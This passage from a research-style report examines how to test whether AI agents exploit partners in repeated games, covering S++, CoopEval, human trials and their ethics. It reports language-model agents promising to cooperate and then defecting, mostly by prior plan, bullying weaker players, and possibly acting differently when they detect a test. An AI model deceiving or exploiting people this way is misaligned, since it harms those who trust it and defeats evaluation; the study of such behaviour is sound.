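Designers can use this contrast to check whether an agent's good behaviour depends on its partner's power to retaliate, but it is too lenient to detect exploitation. An agent that always defects on a cooperator scores zero, the same as pure self-interest, and one that leaves the cooperator with 9 of a possible 30 points gets a positive score. An agent that always cooperates with a defector scores 40, so the results also need to be reported separately for each type of partner.

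If the parties share a single score, the designer can measure interdependence, which is how much each party relies on the other's actions to reach the goal. One way is to count how often one party's action makes the other's next step possible. Suppose a person and an agent fill 20 orders in a simulated kitchen. The agent might chop while the person cooks, each might fill ten orders alone, or the person might do everything while the agent stands still. The team score is 20 in every case, but the count is above zero only when the agent chops for the person. Since the count is zero both when the agent idles and when the two divide the orders evenly, the designer can't detect free-riding from the count alone.

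### Twenty-five algorithms, then people

*Cooperating with Machines* compared 25 algorithms with one another across the 144 kinds of two-player, two-choice game, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. It used six measures, including an algorithm's average payoff, its worst result and how well it survived in a population where successful algorithms spread.

All six measures rate only the algorithm's own success. An algorithm called Bully, which presses its partner to accept the worse side of an unequal outcome, came third on average payoff over 100 rounds, second over 1,000 and joint first over 50,000. Generous tit-for-tat, which copies its partner but forgives some defections, came 11th, 14th and 22nd. It did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games. A designer who used this ranking to choose an agent might well pick one that exploits people.

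S++ was the only algorithm near the top on every measure at every length. It has a set of ready-made strategies and an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the payoff it can get per round. It chooses only from strategies that could reach this level, follows one for several rounds, then moves the level towards what it earned.

If S++ aspires to 3.5 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out fair strategies, which would earn only 3. A partner who refuses unfair terms lowers that aspiration until fair strategies qualify again, but a partner who accepts them keeps it high. Similarly, in simulated games of Chicken, S++ tried to bully a copy of itself and switched to fair play when that failed. Bullying worked against a weaker learning algorithm, so S++ continued it.

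S++'s success against algorithms didn't carry over to people. It readily cooperated with copies of itself, but when people played it in four repeated games, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did no better with one another. The researchers then added short messages at the start of each round and called the new version S#. In the final study, with 66 volunteers and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S#. Messages also raised the payoff of an early version of S# when it played people in a game where the players take turns choosing blocks.

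These results suggest that simulated partners should be able to send and receive messages if the agent will talk to people. The partners should also share two habits that set the volunteers apart from S#. Many volunteers stopped cooperating after mutual cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke promises.

### Language models playing each other

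*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, with each model told to maximise its own points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash counted as two of the six, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. In the single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected whether they reasoned or not, whereas earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Only OpenAI's older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

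They then changed the setting in four ways:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see the partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracting:** players agree in advance to pay one another for particular moves.

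The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium in all four settings, but the results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Setting | Average of all models | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 | GPT-4o, −0.13 |
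| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Qwen3-30B, 0.32 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.09 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Qwen3-30B, 0.40 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.20 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.65 | GPT-4o, 0.50 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | Gemini with reasoning, 0.87 | GPT-4o, 0.24 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | Gemini without reasoning, 1.14 | GPT-4o, 0.45 |

Contracting gave the best average but also the widest gap between models. No outcome in these games gives the players more in total than full cooperation does, and contracts only move points between players, so a model that scores above 1 is receiving points that its co-players would have had under full cooperation. In the single-round games, GPT-4o scored below the mutual-defection level while the other models scored above it. That is exploitation even by this weak standard, but the average of 0.07 doesn't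 show it.

Repetition had the narrowest gap, so a designer who wanted to protect the weakest party might prefer it to contracting despite its lower average. The evidence is thin, because each combination of models played only three times and the margins of error are wide. Some of the gap also comes from the weaker models' own mistakes. For example, GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator when that was its best move. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes ongoing work on whether cooperation can survive among stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

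Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The average score then rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracting. This is encouraging for a market made up entirely of AI agents, but it is less informative about how agents treat people. Part of the rise comes from weaker models dropping out, whereas people who bargain badly would remain in the population. Against the models that remained, GPT-4o would still have scored only 0.25 under mediation and 0.37 under contracting.

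The results for reputation were weak when partners changed every round. The models cooperated less with someone who had just cooperated than with someone who had no record. An agent that passes its tests with one fixed partner should therefore also be tested with a new partner each round.

### When agents announce one move and make another

An agent that can talk can also exploit its partners by promising to cooperate and then defecting. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five language-model agents over ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move.

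Exploitation was clearest in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. But each diner scores more points by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others do.

| Group | Lone Llama agent | Each of the other four | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
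| Llama 4 with four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| Llama 4 with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.10 |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | – | – | 2.00 |

When the other agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The mixed groups did slightly better on average than five copies of GPT-5.2, so a designer who looked only at the group average would miss that Llama was paying for the rest. This is exploitation if the baseline is everyone ordering the expensive meal, because the majority scored above that baseline and Llama scored below it. Llama's shortfall is larger compared with everyone ordering the cheap meal, but the majority also scored lower than they would have in that case.

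Announcing last, after hearing the others, lowered Llama's average to 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, at most 0.45 points in a public goods game.

Counting broken promises doesn't reliably detect this. Five Llama agents playing together broke 98.4% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma yet averaged 2.99 points, because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% and got 2.00. Trust ratings are also unreliable. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they always ordered expensive meals. At first they nearly always lied about it, but within four rounds they were announcing their orders truthfully. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although nobody's payoff had improved.

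The agents' private plans help separate deliberate deception from a change of mind. In the conditions with the most broken promises, agents had already planned to break more than 90% of the promises they broke. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of those it broke. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the real reason for a model's choice, and that their rates don't apply to deployed systems.

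Behaviour can also change quickly. Five Claude agents broke every announcement in their first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6% in the second. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 33% by the fifth round. A one-round test would have overstated how often Claude breaks its announcements and understated how often GPT-5.2 does.

### The case against more toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that further rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can reveal much about agents in real use, because such games leave out most of what matters in practice. But in more complex simulations, it is hard to tell an uncooperative agent from one that reasons badly. An agent may also cooperate only because it isn't yet good at pursuing its goals, so a reassuring result might not hold for more capable agents. And a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave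 differently, especially in a scenario unlike its ordinary work.

*CoopEval* offers some support for these doubts. The models it tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

Tewolde defends simple games by stressing that *CoopEval* is a controlled comparison. The games and models stayed the same while only the setting changed, so the contracts caused the rise from 0.07 to 0.80. A designer can test a reward rule the same way, by training two agents that differ only in the rule. This can show that the rule makes a difference in the game, though the difference may be smaller or absent elsewhere. Tewolde presents his own ranking as a starting point and expects that other versions of the same settings could change it.

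Incompetence also seems less of a worry with newer models. In *CoopEval*, they mostly explained their moves by referring to their own payoff and to what would be stable in equilibrium. Cooperation on those grounds is less likely to be accidental, but it lasts only as long as it benefits the model.

Simple games are also better at exposing failures than at proving safety. If an agent trained under a new rule defects against a steady cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, the rule has failed in one of the easiest cases, and the designer can trace the fault by hand. But cooperation in the game is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it handles someone's rent or medical bills.

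The foundation would rather measure properties of agents one at a time, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, or how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would separately study how each property affects the outcome of an interaction. The foundation accepts that they can then use simulations to check whether the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if an agent seems to copy its partner's last move, researchers can pair it with a simulated partner that defects once and then cooperates again, to see whether the agent also returns to cooperating.

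## Test the rule with people

Simulated partners can reveal that an agent takes advantage of steady cooperators, but not how many people cooperate steadily or how soon the others lose patience. A trial with people can measure both, at least for one game and one group of participants. It can also test the simulations. If some participants play the reference agent, their average payoff should match the comparison payoff predicted using the simulated partner.

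### Who plays with whom

A full trial has four groups, and chance decides which group each person joins.

| The person's partner | What the group's average payoff is for |
|---|---|
| Agent trained with the rule | The result to judge |
| Same agent trained without the rule | Shows whether the rule made the difference |
| Reference agent, such as one that cooperates first and then copies | Checks the simulated comparison payoff |
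| Another person | Gives the typical human standard |

The main outcome is the person's average payoff per round, measured against the chosen comparison payoff. The designer also records the agent's payoff, because the person's shortfall is exploitation only if the agent gained. Secondary outcomes are how often people cooperate, how fair they think their partner was and whether they would play again.

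Because an average can hide the people who lose, the designer should also compare the lowest-paid tenth of each group.

Practical problems can undermine random assignment. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with each other. They ran two of their four groups in Lancaster and, after running out of volunteers there, the other two in Birmingham. They expect this made no difference because both laboratories recruit similar students, but a small difference between groups in different cities could still come from the city.

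Participants should earn money for their points; otherwise they have little reason to mind losing them. Anwar and Georgalos paid 8 pence a point for one game in seven, chosen at random, so that people would take every game seriously. Defecting on a cooperator earned a player 7 extra points, worth 56 pence if that game counted and 8 pence on average.

If people will know in real use that their partner is an AI, they should also know it in the test. To find out whether the word "AI" itself matters, researchers can keep the partner's behaviour fixed and change only its label. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) did this with 236 people. Three people and a simple program each received 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The instructions described the program as either a human or an AI. Any effect of the label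 on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed. People who face a single partner know whom they are taking from, and the American participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiments took more from AI than from humans.

Whether partners should stay or change depends on the rule. A rule that tracks a partner's cumulative payoff needs the same partner for several rounds. Anwar and Georgalos used seven games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and drew the lengths in advance so that everyone played the same number of rounds. Changing partners every round shows how an agent treats people who can't retaliate. A trial can include both, with the single-round pairings last.

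### How many people

Suppose the designer wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points a round. Over ten rounds that is 3 points, the amount a steady cooperator loses when the agent defects once. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 point between people, the usual formula gives

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)² = 2 × 7.84 × 11.1 ≈ 175.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it will detect a true difference of 0.3 four times out of five. Four groups therefore need 700 people.

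The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Plan | People per group |
|---|---|
| Difference 0.3, standard deviation 1 | 175 |
| Difference 0.15 | about 700 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 | about 390 |
| Two main comparisons, each tested at the 2.5% level | about 210 |

Large effects can be detected with far fewer people. Sixty students were enough in the 2014 extortion experiment because students earned 1.5 points more per round against the strongly generous program than against the strongly extortionate one.

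The human–human group needs extra people because the two members of a pair influence each other's payoffs. If payoffs within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the group needs about 260 people to provide as much information as 175 independent people.

If each person played both agents in random order, 88 people could replace two groups of 175, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results. However, people exploited by the first agent might defect on the second, which would make the second agent look worse than it is.

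Some participants will also leave. Of the 310 people who began Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 236 remained in the final sample, partly because one person's departure ended the session for the whole group. At that rate, a designer would have to start with 230 people to finish with 175. Fewer people should leave a game between one person and a machine, but those who do may be reacting to bad treatment. If the analysis drops everyone who quit for that reason, an exploitative agent will look better than it was. The designer should decide before the trial how to count people who quit, for example by scoring the rounds they missed as zero.

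Showing that an agent is safe takes a different test from showing that it is harmful, because a trial that finds no reliable difference may have been too small to detect one. The designer should choose the largest tolerable shortfall, say 0.3 points a round, and require the 95% confidence interval to exclude anything larger. If the agent treats people as well as the comparison does, 175 people per group again give it an 80% chance of passing.

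Mutzner and colleagues used a test of this kind, with a margin of 5 tokens in either direction. They had planned to base their sample size on a pilot, but the pilot's effects were so close to zero that detecting them would have taken an unrealistic number of people. They didn't register the margin before the experiment, which makes the result weaker evidence than if they had. A designer can set the margin in advance without a pilot by basing it on how large a loss would matter.

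### Fair agents and the machine penalty

The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine. It occurs in laboratory games and also on the road, where human drivers are more likely to refuse right of way to a self-driving car than to another human driver. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on overcoming it.

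In one experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Before each round, both partners sent two messages. The partner was another student or one of three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which differed only in their instructions. The selfish agent was told to care only about its own payoff, the cooperative agent to care about both payoffs, and the fair agent to care about fairness and its partner's payoff but put itself first. Half of the students knew what kind of partner they had, and the other half knew only that it might be a human or a machine. With four kinds of partner, this made eight groups of 144 students.

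People who knew cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other people. The estimated gap was 0.11 standard deviations, though with groups of this size the true gap could be around a third of a standard deviation. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, by 0.52 standard deviations, and less still with selfish ones, by 0.97. The pattern was similar among those who hadn't been told.

The study measured cooperation and people's impressions, not harm, and the two can point in opposite directions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the payoffs:

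| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | person gets 70 | person gets 10 |
| **Person defects** | person gets 80 | person gets 40 |

The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, so in nearly every round their partners got 70 points for cooperating or 80 for defecting. Fair agents sometimes defected, which left their partners with 10 or 40. People must therefore have earned more on average with the cooperative agents, even though they cooperated with them less. A designer who chose the agent that drew the most cooperation would have picked one that left its partners with fewer points.

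Fair agents may still have treated people better than other people did, because students often broke their promises to cooperate and fair agents did so only occasionally. But when a fair agent broke its promise, a person who had kept theirs lost 60 points and never met that agent again. Specialists who read the agents' written reasoning attributed most of these breaches to fear of being exploited or dislike of an unequal result. People nevertheless rated fair agents as fairer and much more trustworthy than human partners, so good ratings don't rule out a shortfall.

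Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a small share of their promises. This doesn't justify building agents that break promises, because the result pools three kinds of agent that also differed in other ways, and the researchers describe their findings as correlations. A simple alternative explanation is that people saw an agent that never defects as safe to exploit.

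### One conversation before the game

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether talking helps when people keep the same partner for a whole game. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator got nothing. One group couldn't send messages, a second chatted with GPT-5.2 once before each game, a third chatted with it before every round, and a fourth chatted with another person before every round.

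| Partner and messages | People | Person cooperated | Both cooperated | Person's payoff a round (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no messages | 54 | 49% | 45% | 22 to 33 |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% | 27 to 30 |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% | 28 to 31 |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% | 26 |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one. The effect is probably too large to come from the difference in city. The AI's 8-point advantage over a human partner is less certain because its statistical significance was borderline, it had shrunk to 3 points by the last three games, and the two groups differed in city and in how long they could chat.

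Like the fair-agent study, this one focused on cooperation. The last column is calculated from the published rates, which average over games in slightly different ways. The ranges for the AI are wide because a person who defects gets 37 if the AI cooperates and 17 if it doesn't. Even so, people who chatted before every round probably earned at least as much with the AI as with another person, so by the typical human standard there is no sign that the AI exploited them. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had nearly always defected first.

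The results are less reassuring about agents that break their promises. In the first round of a game, before the AI had made a move, 58% of people cooperated without messages and about 92% did after a chat, when they had only the AI's words to rely on. GPT-5.2 usually did what it had said it would, but an agent that made the same promises and then defected would have exploited nearly everyone who chatted with it.

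People who chatted before every round may also have been slower to protect themselves from the AI. Unconditional cooperation best fitted the choices of 40% of those playing the AI and 15% of those playing a human. The most common strategy with human partners was to copy the partner's last move. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few defections that it is hard to tell people who would always cooperate from those who would have retaliated. People who threatened to punish a defection also carried out the threat only about half the time.

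If an agent will talk with people in real use, a trial of its reward rule should let people talk with it and measure what they lose by believing what it says.

### Warmth, partner choice and bargaining

McKee and colleagues had 501 people play Coins, the game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. They studied how warm and competent an agent seems and whether people choose it as a partner. Mutzner and colleagues cite the study among research linking such impressions to people's willingness to cooperate with AI.

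Impressions and partner choice don't measure harm, but harm is easy to count in the game Coins. If an agent takes five of a person's coins, the person loses 10 points, however friendly the agent seemed.

A person's choice to stay also depends on the alternative. A steady cooperator gets 1.91 points a round against the extortioner with *k* = 3, and so is better off staying if the only other option is worth 1 point, but not if it is worth 2.5. A trial that uses willingness to continue as an outcome should offer an alternative worth about as much as the comparison payoff.

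*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that infer what other players value from the offers those players accept or reject. Players in groups of three began with ten chips of each colour and took turns proposing swaps. Each player had private values for the chips. One player, for instance, gained $1.80 by trading nine red chips they valued at 10 cents each for nine blue chips they valued at 30 cents each.

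In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain, OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%, and the Bayesian agents did better than either. But people played only with people, and each kind of agent only with its own kind, so the experiment didn't measure how much the agents would harm people or cooperate with them. It also doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have kept making generous offers to people, or whether people would have accepted the Bayesian agents' demands.

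Its design would still suit a test of whether agents harm the people they trade with. The researchers assigned the values, so they knew what every trade was worth to each player, which designers can rarely know outside a laboratory. They also gave the agents the same starting chips and values as the human groups. A designer could replace one person in a group with an agent, then compare the other two players' gains with those of players who had the same chips and values in an all-human group.

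Final payments couldn't fall below zero, so someone who lost $2 by trading would have received the same bonus as someone who broke even. Such a floor protects participants, but the analysis in a new test should use gains and losses from before the floor is applied.

The negotiation study with fair and selfish agents and the 2014 extortion experiment both recorded what people received from machines, so they are closer models for a trial of a reward rule than the larger studies of cooperation.

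### What a short game leaves out

Someone who doesn't mind losing a few pence may act very differently when a month's rent is at stake. Higher stakes could make people more careful, or could make them accept worse terms because they would lose more by refusing. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so their results don't show which happens.

Short games also give an agent little time to change its partner's habits. In the fair-agent study, no pair met twice. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, games averaged just over four rounds, and the AI began each game with no memory of the last. An agent that behaved generously for weeks before lowering its offers would look excellent in both studies. A designer would have to bring the same people back for many sessions, and let the agent remember them, to detect this.

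A ten-round trial could also overstate the harm an agent does over a year, because people who lose out at first may learn to refuse.

A longer study could also follow how people treat each other afterwards. The bargaining comparison raises the possibility that regularly dealing with aggressive agents would gradually make people less fair. Mutzner and colleagues had participants play one round of a prisoner's dilemma after the group game and found no effect of the AI label. The same follow-up could show whether being exploited by an agent makes people less cooperative with the next person they meet.

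Most participants in the fair-agent and communication studies were university students. They had read the payoffs and had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing, whereas customers of a real agent may not know what a good deal would be. Each result also comes from one version of a model. Anwar and Georgalos fixed the exact version of GPT-5.2 they used, but companies replace their models often, and each replacement would need at least a smaller trial.

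### Exposing people to an exploitative agent

Participants who play with the agent trained without the rule may lose money by design. In the fair-agent study's game, an agent that always defected against someone who kept cooperating would have cost that person 36 yuan over ten rounds, more than half the average payment of about 63 yuan. That loss wouldn't do most students lasting damage, but it isn't trivial, and it would be largest for the participants who trusted the agent most.

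One defence of having some people play with the agent without the rule is that nobody can otherwise show that the rule works, and many more people may meet the untested agent later. This is a good argument for a small, well-run comparison, unless simulations have already shown that the agent takes nearly everything from cooperators. In that case, the designer should fix the agent before anyone plays with it. If the agent without the rule is already in public use, the trial exposes people to nothing new.

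Designers can also assign fewer people to the agent without the rule. A trial with 131 people playing that agent and 262 playing the agent with the rule can detect the same difference as a trial with 175 in each group. It needs 43 more people in total but exposes 44 fewer to the worse agent. Designers can also set a limit on average losses in advance and stop the group without the rule early if its losses pass that limit.

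Participants should know before they agree to take part that their partner may try to earn more at their expense. This warning will make some of them more cautious, so the trial may understate what the agent would take from people who had no warning. That seems acceptable. The designer can give everyone the same warning so that it doesn't favour one group.

Lying about the partner is harder to justify. Mutzner and colleagues told some participants that a program was a human. They questioned everyone afterwards, and nearly a fifth of the participants had doubted the description of their group. Wang and colleagues avoided a false statement by telling people that their partner might be a human or a machine. Researchers testing a reward rule can usually tell participants the truth, because they are studying how the agent treats people, not what people think it is.

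Participants should be free to stop and keep what they have earned. After the trial, the designer can explain what the agent was doing and pay those it exploited the difference between their earnings and the comparison payoff. Announcing the payment beforehand would leave people no reason to resist a bad deal. Not mentioning it until the end is a small concealment that leaves participants better off, and an ethics committee should approve it in advance.

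People who depend on an agent, struggle to understand its offers or rarely refuse anything have the most to gain from a rule against exploitation. A trial that exposed them to an agent without the rule would also be the hardest to defend. A designer can instead test only the agent with the rule on them, after it has passed with less vulnerable people, and compare the results with what human partners gave people in the same position.
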